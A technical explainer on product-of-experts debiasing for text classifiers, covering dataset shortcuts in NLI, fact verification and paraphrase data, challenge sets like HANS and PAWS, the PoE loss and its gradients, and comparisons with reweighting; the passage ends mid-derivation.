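# Product-of-experts debiasing for natural language understanding: how it works, why it works and when it fails

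## What are dataset shortcuts, and how do tests reveal them?

Product-of-experts debiasing trains text classifiers to depend less on shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the training data that predict the correct label in that dataset but not in the task itself. Many papers call these patterns dataset biases. For instance, in some collections of sentence pairs, the word "not" appears mostly in contradictions, so a classifier can score well there by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. The method trains the classifier together with a second model that captures the shortcut, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, and discards the second model at the end.

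Three groups proposed the method in 2019: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*; He, Zha and Wang in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*; and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use models that are small by 2026 standards.

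### Classifiers, tasks and training data

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. It computes a raw score for each label, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 2, 0 and −1 for three labels give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, averaged over all examples, where $y$ is the correct label. If the first label is correct, the loss is 0.17; if the third is, it is 3.17. Any pattern that gives the right label most of the time therefore lowers the average loss, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

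Most of the research uses three tasks, each of which requires the classifier to compare two texts. In natural language inference (NLI), the texts are a premise and a hypothesis, and the premise either entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In an example from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the premise describes kids working at computers with a teacher's help, and the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room" contradicts it. NLI has two large English training sets. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,000 pairs based on image captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing. MNLI has a "matched" test set, from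 the genres in the training data, and a "mismatched" one, from genres absent from it (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017).

In fact verification, a claim is paired with a passage of evidence and labeled "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", depending on how the evidence bears on the claim. In an example from *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, by Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), the claim is "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life" and the evidence places him in a Los Angeles street gang, so the label is "refutes". The standard dataset, FEVER, contains 185,445 claims that annotators made by revising sentences from Wikipedia, according to *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart.

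Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", a pair from *PAWS* by Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), are not paraphrases. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora.

Most of these experiments use BERT as the classifier. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on a large body of unlabelled text. Adapting it to a new task, known as fine-tuning, takes one added output layer and some further training on labelled examples. In 2018, BERT achieved the best results yet on eleven language tasks, including 86.7% on MNLI. This made it a strong baseline, and its smaller version, BERT-base, with a little over 100 million parameters, was small enough for any laboratory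 to fine-tune. Later papers kept using BERT so that their scores would be comparable. As late as 2023, Wang, Huang and colleagues used BERT-base in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* because earlier debiasing work had.

### When a pattern counts as a shortcut

The problem is wider than language. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of it. For text classifiers He and colleagues gave a formal definition. Call the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$, and suppose that an input $x$ has two parts, $b(x)$ and $g(x)$, which are independent of each other once the label $y$ is known. The joint probability then splits into three factors:

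$$p(x,y) = p(g(x)\mid y)\; p(y\mid b(x))\; p(b(x)).$$

The first factor relates the label to $g(x)$, for example the meaning of the two sentences, and is the same under $P$ and $Q$. The third factor, the frequency of the feature $b(x)$, may also stay the same. The second factor changes, so $p(y\mid b(x)) \neq q(y\mid b(x))$. In the earlier example, "not" is as common in the test data as in the training data, but it is no longer associated with the contradiction label.

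Nobody can identify a shortcut from the training data alone, because the definition refers to a distribution that the model's designers have not seen. He et al. write that good performance on $Q$ is impossible without additional information, so they rely on knowledge of what $b(x)$ might be.

Deleting the feature behind a shortcut rarely works for text, because the words that carry the shortcut also carry meaning. Removing "not" from a sentence, for example, reverses its meaning. Clark and colleagues contrast this with fairness research, which often aims to remove information about gender or ethnicity from a model, whereas the features behind these shortcuts are essential to the task.

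Deleting examples is not much better. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, considered dropping every contradiction that contains "no". The word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so a model could learn a new shortcut, treating "no" as evidence against contradiction. Easy examples also teach real facts about language, such as that a dog is an animal. When He and colleagues removed all the training examples that a model could label correctly from the hypothesis alone, BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell from 84.5% to 65.5%.

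### Accuracy from half the input

That hypothesis-only model is also the simplest way to measure the problem. The hypothesis alone should barely help a classifier, since the label describes its relation to the premise. But He and colleagues got 61.8% on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI from a BERT model that received only hypotheses, compared with 34.2% and 35.4% from always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues had earlier scored higher, 67.0% and 53.9%, with fastText, a much simpler classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), a hypothesis-only model significantly outperformed the most-common-label rule on six of ten NLI datasets. Researchers still start with such a model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, describes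 one built on ELECTRA, another pretrained language model.

FEVER has the same weakness. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, a BERT model that received only the claim scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. BERT might have stored some of the facts, because its pretraining text included Wikipedia. To check whether this explained the score, the researchers trained an older network on the claims twice, once with pretrained word vectors and once with random ones, which could hold no knowledge of the world. Accuracy was 57.3% with the pretrained vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage must come from the wording of the claims.

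Even a model that receives both sentences can lack the information needed to determine how they relate. He et al. built one from handcrafted features: which words the sentences share, how much they overlap, whether a negation word occurs, and how much their lengths differ. It reached 76.7% accuracy on SNLI and 65.4% on MNLI. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, since shared words are evidence about meaning, but the model had no access to word order.

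### Where the cues come from

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI. They wrote three for each premise they saw, one definitely true (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). People who do this hundreds of times develop routines, and Gururangan and colleagues found traces of these routines in the hypotheses. Workers negated something to write a contradiction, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of that label. They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or purpose that the premise did not mention, which also made these hypotheses longer. They wrote entailments by making the wording vaguer, such as replacing "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because their example paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors".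 Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most closely tied to entailment.

Another quick way to write an entailment is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is an entailment well over 90% of the time. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted such pairs in the MNLI training set for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) and found 2,158 that fit the rule "full overlap means entailment" and only 261 that break it. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation instead of abandoning the rule.

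FEVER's annotators often used a negative phrase to turn a true claim into a false one. Schuster and colleagues found that 83% of training claims containing "did not" are labeled "refutes", as are 88% of those containing "failed to". QQP uses real questions, so its cue comes from how the pairs were selected. Most of the non-paraphrases are related questions with different wording. Zhang and colleagues found that 80% of the roughly 1,000 pairs made of exactly the same words are paraphrases.

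### Challenge sets

If a model reaches high accuracy from half the input, a shortcut must be available, but a model given the whole input may not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers build challenge sets, which are test sets where a particular shortcut gives wrong or uninformative answers.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three forms of the word-overlap rule. The broadest form, lexical overlap, treats every hypothesis made of words from the premise as entailed, so it wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". The subsequence form covers hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced". The constituent form covers hypotheses that are a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "The artist slept" in "If the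 artist slept, the actor ran". For each form, they wrote five templates where the rule is right and five where it is wrong, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template.

A model that relied wholly on overlap would get every entailment pair in HANS right and every other pair wrong, for 50% overall. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, came close to that pattern, scoring 95% to 99% on the entailment pairs and 4% to 16% on the rest, depending on the form. When the hypothesis only swapped subject and object, BERT got none right. People made errors on HANS too, with crowd workers averaging 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, so overlap did not mislead them.

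The SNLI and MNLI hard sets are subsets of the existing test sets. Gururangan and colleagues kept only the examples that their hypothesis-only fastText classifier got wrong, so that classifier scores zero on them, and other hypothesis-only models should do badly. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues later repeated the procedure on MNLI's development data, so researchers didn't have to submit every model to an online evaluation system.

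Schuster and colleagues built FEVER-Symmetric from existing pairs of claims and evidence. In one pair, for example, the claim says that Tim Roth is an English actor and the evidence agrees. They then wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact, so that both claim and evidence say he is American. Combining each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs, both with the opposite label. Each claim now appears once with each label, so predicting the label from the claim alone is right only half the time. The full set has 956 pairs, made from 239 originals.

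Zhang and colleagues made PAWS by swapping words within a sentence, using a language model to keep the result fluent. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" turns into "Can a good person become bad?" Five people then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. For the Wikipedia part, they also translated sentences into German and back, which yields true paraphrases with high word overlap. In the Quora part, PAWS-QQP, 31.3% of pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labeled pairs as paraphrases whenever their words matched would be right about 31% of the time.

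Adversarial SQuAD tests a different task, reading comprehension, in which the model answers a question by selecting text from a paragraph. The shortcut is to choose text near words that also occur in the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, exploited it by adding a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph. Their program changed the names, numbers and key words in the question, made up an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement, which crowd workers then corrected. For example, the correct answer to a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII was John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered Jeff Dean.

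AddSent lowered the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 75.4 to 36.4 across sixteen models. It uses whichever approved sentence lowers a given model's score the most. AddOneSent is milder because it picks an approved sentence at random, and human readers lost only 3.4 points on it.

The next table gives the accuracy of ordinary BERT, without any debiasing, on the four kinds of challenge set for the three main tasks.

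| Challenge set | Ordinary test data | Challenge set | Shortcut alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 84.5% | 61.9% | 50% | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| SNLI hard | 90.5% | 80.5% | 0% (fastText) | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| MNLI hard (mismatched) | 84.5% | 77.6% | 0% (fastText) | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 86.0% | 56.5% | 50% | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
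| PAWS-QQP | 90.5% | 33.5% | about 31% | Zhang and colleagues |

BERT did little better on PAWS-QQP and FEVER-Symmetric than the shortcut alone would have done. It kept most of its accuracy on the hard sets, so it must have learned a lot about how premise and hypothesis relate, in addition to the hypothesis cues.

BERT was capable of more than these scores suggest. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on QQP did not change. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, and BERT became almost perfect on HANS, though this is a weaker result because the training and test pairs came from the same templates. The low scores were mostly due to the original training data, in which shortcuts worked. But each shortcut needs its own set of extra examples, and Schuster and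 colleagues judged a large symmetric training set for FEVER too expensive to make. Product-of-experts debiasing instead keeps the flawed data and changes the loss.

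## How does product-of-experts training work, step by step?

Multiplying models' probabilities predates debiasing. In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) combined several models of the same data, which he called experts, by multiplying the probabilities they give to each possible observation and rescaling the results to sum to one. Averaging probabilities is more common, but a product can be more sharply peaked than any of the models in it, which is impossible for an average. Suppose one expert on English sentences covers tense agreement and another covers number agreement. A sentence with correct tenses but a plural verb after a singular noun gets a high probability from the first expert and a low one from the second, and the low probability is enough to rule it out. Hinton (2000) set out the same principle earlier in a technical report with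 the same title.

Hinton's experts gave probabilities to whole images and other large pieces of data, so the rescaling required a sum over every possible image. That sum makes training hard, and much of the 2002 paper develops a way around it. For a classifier with three labels, the sum has only three terms and is easy to compute. The debiasing papers also use the experts for a different purpose. Hinton trained all the experts together and kept them, while Clark and colleagues and He and colleagues, who worked on the idea at the same time, train one expert to capture the shortcut and discard it after training.

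### The procedure

Write $b_k$ for the probability that the biased model gives to label $k$, and $p_k$ for the main model's probability. The combined prediction, or ensemble, is

$$e_k = \frac{b_k\,p_k}{\sum_j b_j\,p_j}.$$

Training then has five steps:

1. Train the biased model on the training set with ordinary cross-entropy, giving it only the information behind the shortcut, such as the hypothesis without the premise.
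2. Freeze the biased model, so that its parameters no longer change.
3. For each training example, run both models, add the logarithms of their probabilities label by label, and apply softmax to the sums. This gives $e$.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss $-\log e_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, and use it to update the main model only.
5. After training, discard the biased model and classify new texts with $p$ alone.

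Clark and colleagues call this the "bias product" and write it as $\mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$. The formula adds logarithms for convenience, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The main model keeps its usual architecture and needs no extra computation to run after training.

For example, an NLI pair might have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. A biased model whose only input is word overlap might assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to entailment, neutral and contradiction, while the main model, partway through training, assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.450, 0.015 and 0.010. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.475, gives an ensemble prediction of about 0.947, 0.032 and 0.021.

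If the correct label is entailment, the loss falls from $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ for the main model alone to 0.05 for the ensemble. If the correct label is neutral, the loss rises from 1.20 to 3.46. The main model's prediction is the same in both cases, but the ensemble lowers the loss when the shortcut is right and raises it when the shortcut is wrong.

Some papers add the two models' logits instead of their log-probabilities. He and colleagues do this, as do Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. The result is identical. If the biased model's logits are $w_1, \dots, w_K$, then

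$$\log b_k = w_k - \log \sum_j e^{w_j},$$

and the second term is the same for every label. Softmax ignores any number added equally to all the logits, because the number cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The same holds for the main model's logits $m_k$, so $\mathrm{softmax}(m + w) = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$. In the example, logits of (2.89, 0, 0) produce the biased model's probabilities and (0.92, 0.41, 0) produce the main model's. Their sum is (3.81, 0.41, 0), and softmax turns this into 0.947, 0.032 and 0.021 again.

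### Training both models at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues merged the two stages into one run. Their biased model is a small classifier attached to the main model during training. The two may share parameters, such as the encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of numbers. At each training step, the biased model's own cross-entropy loss trains the biased classifier, and the product-of-experts (PoE) loss trains the main model.

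The biased model's loss must not reach the shared encoder. Otherwise, training would adjust the encoder to make the label easier to predict from the hypothesis alone, which would strengthen the shortcut in the model being debiased. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore stop that loss from backpropagating into any shared parameters.

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) calls the joint version "end-to-end" and the version with a frozen biased model a "pipeline". Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported results similar to those of Clark and colleagues, and described the advantage of joint training as convenience. In joint training, the biased model's predictions change during the run. An untrained classifier typically gives nearly equal probabilities to all labels, so joint training starts close to ordinary training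 and moves away from it as the biased classifier improves.

The product can also include several shortcuts at once. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train a separate biased model for each shortcut and add all their log-probabilities to the main model's. They avoided training a single classifier on all the biased features because it could learn relations between them. Suppose a second biased model, which receives only the hypothesis, gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the example above. The ensemble prediction becomes 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, because the second model's evidence against entailment cancels a little of the first model's evidence for it.

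### How the biased model changes each update

The size of the loss matters less than its gradient, which determines how training changes the main model. Write $s_k = m_k + w_k$ for the summed logits. The loss for one example is

$$L = -\log e_y = -s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The biased model is frozen, so $w_k$ is a constant, and a small change in $m_k$ changes $s_k$ by the same amount. Differentiating gives

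$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k} = e_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Ordinary cross-entropy gives $p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$. The only change is that the ensemble's probability has replaced the main model's. A negative gradient means that the update raises the logit, and a positive one means that the update lowers it.

If the label in the example is entailment, the size of the gradient on the entailment logit falls from 0.5 to 0.053, so the pair has little effect on the main model's training. As the biased model's probability for the correct label approaches 1, so does the ensemble's, whatever the main model predicts, and the gradient approaches zero.

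The biased model's guess must be confident as well as correct to have this effect. If the biased model gave entailment 0.4 and the other two labels 0.3 each, the ensemble's probability for entailment would be 0.57, and the gradient would be 0.43 in size, not much less than the original 0.5. A biased model that gives every label one third has no effect, because its probabilities cancel in the formula for $e_k$ and the main model receives the ordinary gradient.

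If the label is neutral, the biased model is confidently wrong, and the gradient on the neutral logit rises from 0.7 in ordinary training to 0.968. It also stays large until the main model gives neutral a much higher probability than ordinary training would require. Suppose that after more training the main model gives neutral 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The gradient in ordinary training would be only 0.1. But the biased model gives entailment 18 times the probability of neutral, which exactly offsets the main model's 18-to-1 ratio in favor of neutral over entailment. The ensemble therefore gives neutral and entailment 0.486 each, and the gradient is still 0.514.

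Sanh and colleagues showed the same effect for a classifier with two labels, where each model has a single logit. When the correct answer is the positive label, the gradient with respect to the main model's logit $m$ is $\sigma(m + w) - 1$, where $w$ is the biased model's logit and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Changing $w$ shifts the ordinary gradient curve horizontally. A main model with $m = 5$ gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3%, so its gradient in ordinary training has a magnitude of only 0.007. If $w = -5$, the magnitude rises to 0.5, which is what an undecided model ($m = 0$) would get in ordinary training. If $w = 5$, even an undecided main model gets a gradient of magnitude 0.007.

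The examples that the biased model gets confidently wrong matter most, because they push the main model away from the shortcut. Without them, the method would do little to discourage the shortcut. To check whether MNLI contains such examples, Sanh and colleagues plotted how certain and how correct their biased model was on the training set. They found many examples that it got confidently right, many that it was uncertain about and many that it got confidently wrong.

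Because updates are weak on examples the bias model gets confidently right, the main model may keep making mistakes on them. Suppose the label is entailment and the main model gives it only 0.2, with 0.4 for each of the other labels. The main model would get this pair wrong at test time, but the ensemble gives entailment 0.82, so the gradient is 0.18 instead of 0.8. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that the method therefore in effect reduces the amount of training data. They wrote that training would ideally force the main model to solve those examples by other means, but suspected that this would require finer control over how a model solves each one.

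Sanh and colleagues reduced the problem by adding the main model's ordinary cross-entropy to the PoE loss, with a weight of 0.3. In the original example, this raises the gradient for entailment from 0.053 to 0.203. The added term also restores some of the incentive to use the shortcut, so the combined loss is a compromise between accuracy on ordinary data and resistance to the shortcut.

### Fitting what the biased model misses

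He et al. arrived at the same loss through residual fitting and named their method DRiFt, for "Debias by Residual Fitting". They train the biased model first and hold its logits fixed, then train the main model so that the sum of the two models' logits predicts the training labels as well as possible. The main model therefore learns the residual, which is the part of the target that the biased model fails to predict.

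Suppose that pairs with full word overlap are entailments 90% of the time in the training data, and that nothing else in the input helps predict their labels. The biased model's probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 would already be the best possible prediction. Since the main model could not improve on this prediction, the average loss would be lowest if it gave the three labels equal probabilities, and it would learn nothing from the overlap.

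He and colleagues also showed how the loss differs from the ordinary one. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $e_y$ gives

$$-\log e_y = -\log p_y + \log \sum_k b_k\,p_k - \log b_y.$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The last term depends only on the biased model, so it does not affect the main model's training. In the worked example, the last term is 0.11 if the label is entailment and 3.00 if it is neutral, which accounts for most of the difference between the two PoE losses. The gradient is therefore a better guide than the loss to how an example affects the main model.

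The middle term debiases the main model by pushing its prediction away from the biased model's. This happens because training minimizes the logarithm of $\sum_k b_k p_k$, and that sum is large when both models favor the same labels. The term's gradient with respect to logit $k$ is $e_k - p_k$, which does not depend on the correct label. The next table shows how this gradient combines with the ordinary gradient in the example.

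| Source of the gradient | Entailment logit | Neutral logit | Contradiction logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle term, whatever the label | 0.447 | −0.268 | −0.179 |
| Ordinary loss, label entailment | −0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| PoE loss, label entailment | −0.053 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| Ordinary loss, label neutral | 0.500 | −0.700 | 0.200 |
| PoE loss, label neutral | 0.947 | −0.968 | 0.021 |

The middle term always lowers the entailment logit here, because the shortcut suggests entailment. When entailment is correct, the ordinary loss raises that logit, and the two effects nearly cancel. When neutral is correct, both the middle term and the ordinary loss lower it.

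This cancelling slows training. He et al. found that their debiased models converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four, and two older networks, DA and ESIM, for 80 passes instead of 30.

### When the shortcut predicts every label

To test the method under controlled conditions, He and colleagues planted a shortcut in SNLI by putting the name of a label, followed by the word "and", in front of every hypothesis. In the training data, this label was correct with a chosen probability, called the cheating rate, and random otherwise. In the test data it was always random, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

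Researchers often have only a rough idea of where a shortcut lies. To imitate this, He and colleagues gave their biased model the whole hypothesis, without marking which words mattered. They then trained BERT, DA and ESIM with the ordinary loss and with DRiFt. With the ordinary loss, accuracy held up when the shortcut was mild but fell once the cheating rate passed 0.6. At a rate of 0.9, it was about 20% lower than without the planted words. With DRiFt, the largest fall was about 5%.

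DRiFt was less accurate than ordinary training when there was no planted shortcut. He et al. attributed this to the biased model, which also learned useful information from the hypothesis and so kept the main model from fully learning that information.

They also considered an ideal biased model that is certain of the label when the planted word was put there to reveal it, and completely uncertain otherwise. Examples of the first kind would produce no gradient and the rest would produce the ordinary gradient, so training would amount to deleting the first kind. No real model could do this from the planted word alone, because a random label name looks the same as a deliberate one, but the calculation gives an upper bound. Even with this ideal model, accuracy fell at high cheating rates because few examples remained to learn from.

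At a cheating rate of 1, the planted word gives the correct label in every training example. The biased model becomes perfect, the gradient vanishes on every example, and the main model learns nothing. On the test data, it guesses at random. A model with ordinary training does too, because it can fit the training data using only the planted word. PoE training depends on examples where the shortcut fails, and this data contains none. He et al. concluded that a shortcut this complete requires further information, such as new or altered examples.

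Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20,000 MNLI examples with a biased model not designed around the planted feature. They saw the same pattern. At cheating rates of 0.6 and above, accuracy fell faster with ordinary training than with PoE. PoE's accuracy also fell as the rate approached 1, a situation they compared to learning from only a handful of examples.

### Reweighting and debiased focal loss

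If the aim is to learn from the exceptions, a simpler method is to give them more weight. Clark and colleagues used this as a baseline, which they called reweighting. It multiplies the main model's ordinary loss on each example by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label:

$$L_{\text{reweight}} = -(1 - b_y)\,\log p_y.$$

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed a more general version, debiased focal loss:

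$$L_{\text{DFL}} = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

The name comes from focal loss, an earlier method that gives less weight to examples a classifier already gets right. Focal loss computes the weight from the classifier's own probability $p_y$ instead of $b_y$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy and setting it to 1 gives reweighting. Larger values reduce the weight of shortcut examples further, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used 2 as their default. With several biased models, they average the models' outputs before computing the weight.

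The next table compares the methods on the worked example, giving the size of the gradient on the correct label's logit.

| Loss | Label entailment (shortcut right) | Label neutral (shortcut wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| PoE | 0.053 | 0.968 |
| Reweighting | 0.050 | 0.665 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.005 | 0.632 |

PoE and reweighting have almost the same effect when the shortcut is right, but they differ when it is wrong because PoE can enlarge a gradient and a weight between 0 and 1 cannot. With a frozen biased model, each example's weight also stays fixed throughout training, while the effect of PoE depends on the main model's current prediction. In the earlier example, once the main model had reached 0.9 for neutral, reweighting would give a gradient of 0.095, compared with 0.514 for PoE.

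Reweighting shrinks the gradients on all three logits by the same factor, so it cannot change which labels the update separates. PoE changes each logit's gradient individually.

Later work treated the two methods as separate. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) implemented both with a biased model that stayed fixed while the main model trained. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) included several kinds of reweighting in its comparisons.

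*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses the term "product of experts" loosely, for a method that gives each example a single weight, $1/(c^{\lambda} + \epsilon)$, where $c$ is the biased model's highest probability for any label. The method does not multiply the two models' predictions. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the biased model is right. In the worked example, $c$ is 0.9 whatever the correct label, so the pair gets a low weight even if the label is neutral, which is the case where real PoE training strengthens the update.

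### A shortcut that rules out one label

Clark and colleagues built two synthetic versions of MNLI that show when the difference between PoE and reweighting matters. In both, they added the token "0", "1" or "2" to the start of each hypothesis, one for each label. In the Indicator version, the token matched the correct label 80% of the time. In the Excluder version, it matched only 3% of the time, so a model could usually use it to rule out one label but learned almost nothing from it about which of the other two was correct. In the test data, the tokens were random.

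The biased model predicted the label from the token alone. The main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM. To get an upper bound, Clark and colleagues also trained a model on data with random tokens, which gave it no shortcut to learn. The table shows accuracy on test data with random tokens and, in parentheses, on test data where the shortcut still worked.

| Training | Indicator | Excluder |
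|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.36% (86.49%) | 68.06% (83.56%) |
| Reweighting | 75.44% (82.74%) | 70.36% (83.29%) |
| PoE | 76.27% (81.32%) | 77.33% (80.41%) |
| Unbiased | 78.94% (78.94%) | 78.94% (78.94%) |

On Indicator, both methods recovered more than 60% of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. On Excluder, PoE recovered about 85% and reweighting only about 21%, because the reweighted model must still have been using the shortcut. It scored almost as high as an ordinary model when the shortcut worked (figures in parentheses).

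When the token for entailment appears, a biased model that matches the training frequencies gives entailment 0.03 and each of the other labels 0.485. The correct label is one of those two in 97% of cases, so the weight is 1 − 0.485 = 0.515. Nearly every example gets this weight, and multiplying almost all the losses by the same number hardly changes what the model learns. Clark and colleagues concluded from this that reweighting needs at least a few examples that are free of the shortcut.

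If the main model again predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the correct label is neutral, the ordinary gradients on the three logits are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. Reweighting shrinks them to 0.26, −0.36 and 0.10, but the update still pushes entailment down, so the model still learns to associate the token with "not entailment". With PoE, the ensemble gives entailment only 0.06, because the biased model already gives it a low probability. The gradients are then 0.06, −0.43 and 0.38, so the update mostly teaches the main model to tell neutral from contradiction, which the token does not help with.

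These conditions favor PoE because Clark and colleagues gave the biased model exactly the token they had planted. PoE did worse on a third synthetic dataset, in which a second feature indicated when the planted token was unreliable. Reweighting can also be better on natural data. On HANS, where the shortcut points to a single label, reweighting helped BERT slightly more than PoE did, but it had little effect in Clark and colleagues' question-answering experiments.

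## Why should the main model learn the task rather than the shortcut?

The gradients describe single updates, but the result of many thousands of updates depends on which main model gives the lowest average loss on the training data. Clark and colleagues used Bayes' rule to argue that this model predicts the label from everything except the shortcut. Their argument relies on an independence assumption, which they deliberately violated in one experiment and which later researchers have questioned for text.

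### The Bayes decomposition

The input $x$ consists of the shortcut, $x^b$, and the task evidence, $x^t$, which is everything else in it. In the synthetic data described above, $x^b$ is the token at the start of the hypothesis and $x^t$ is the two sentences. The assumption is that $x^b$ and $x^t$ are independent given the label. Among contradictions, for instance, the token "1" must be equally common whatever the sentences are about. He and colleagues included the same condition in their definition of dataset bias.

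Clark and colleagues then derived the probability of a label $y$ as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(y\mid x) &= P(y\mid x^b, x^t)\\
&\propto P(y\mid x^t)\,P(x^b\mid y, x^t)\\
&= P(y\mid x^t)\,P(x^b\mid y)\\
&= P(y\mid x^t)\,\frac{P(y\mid x^b)\,P(x^b)}{P(y)}\\
&\propto \frac{P(y\mid x^t)\,P(y\mid x^b)}{P(y)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". This factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

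The first line splits the input into its two parts. The second applies Bayes' rule while holding $x^t$ fixed. The third uses the independence assumption to drop $x^t$ from the last factor, and this is the only step that can be false. The fourth applies Bayes' rule to $P(x^b\mid y)$, and the fifth drops $P(x^b)$, which is the same for every label. The division by $P(y)$ remains because $P(y\mid x^t)$ and $P(y\mid x^b)$ both reflect how common the label is, and their product would otherwise count that twice.

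The quantity of interest is $P(y\mid x^t)$, the label's probability given the task evidence alone. Clark and colleagues could not train a model on $x^t$ directly, because there is usually no way to produce a version of a text without the shortcut. But a biased model can estimate $P(y\mid x^b)$, and the labels in the training data show what $P(y\mid x)$ is. Dividing one by the other isolates the task evidence. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) gives the same result as a subtraction of logarithms:

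$$\log P(y\mid x^t) = \log P(y\mid x) - \log P(y\mid x^b) + C.$$

The term $C$ includes $\log P(y)$, so it is the same for all labels only if they are equally common.

### What the best main model predicts

Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. In PoE training the loss applies to the ensemble, so the ensemble should match $P(y\mid x)$. The biased model is frozen, and the main model has to supply whatever is missing. As Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, put it, the best main model $p^*$ satisfies

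$$p^*_k \propto \frac{P(k\mid x)}{b_k}.$$

This formula holds whether or not the shortcut and the task evidence are independent. If they are, and if the biased model's output equals $P(y\mid x^b)$, the decomposition turns it into

$$p^*_y \propto \frac{P(y\mid x^t)}{P(y)}.$$

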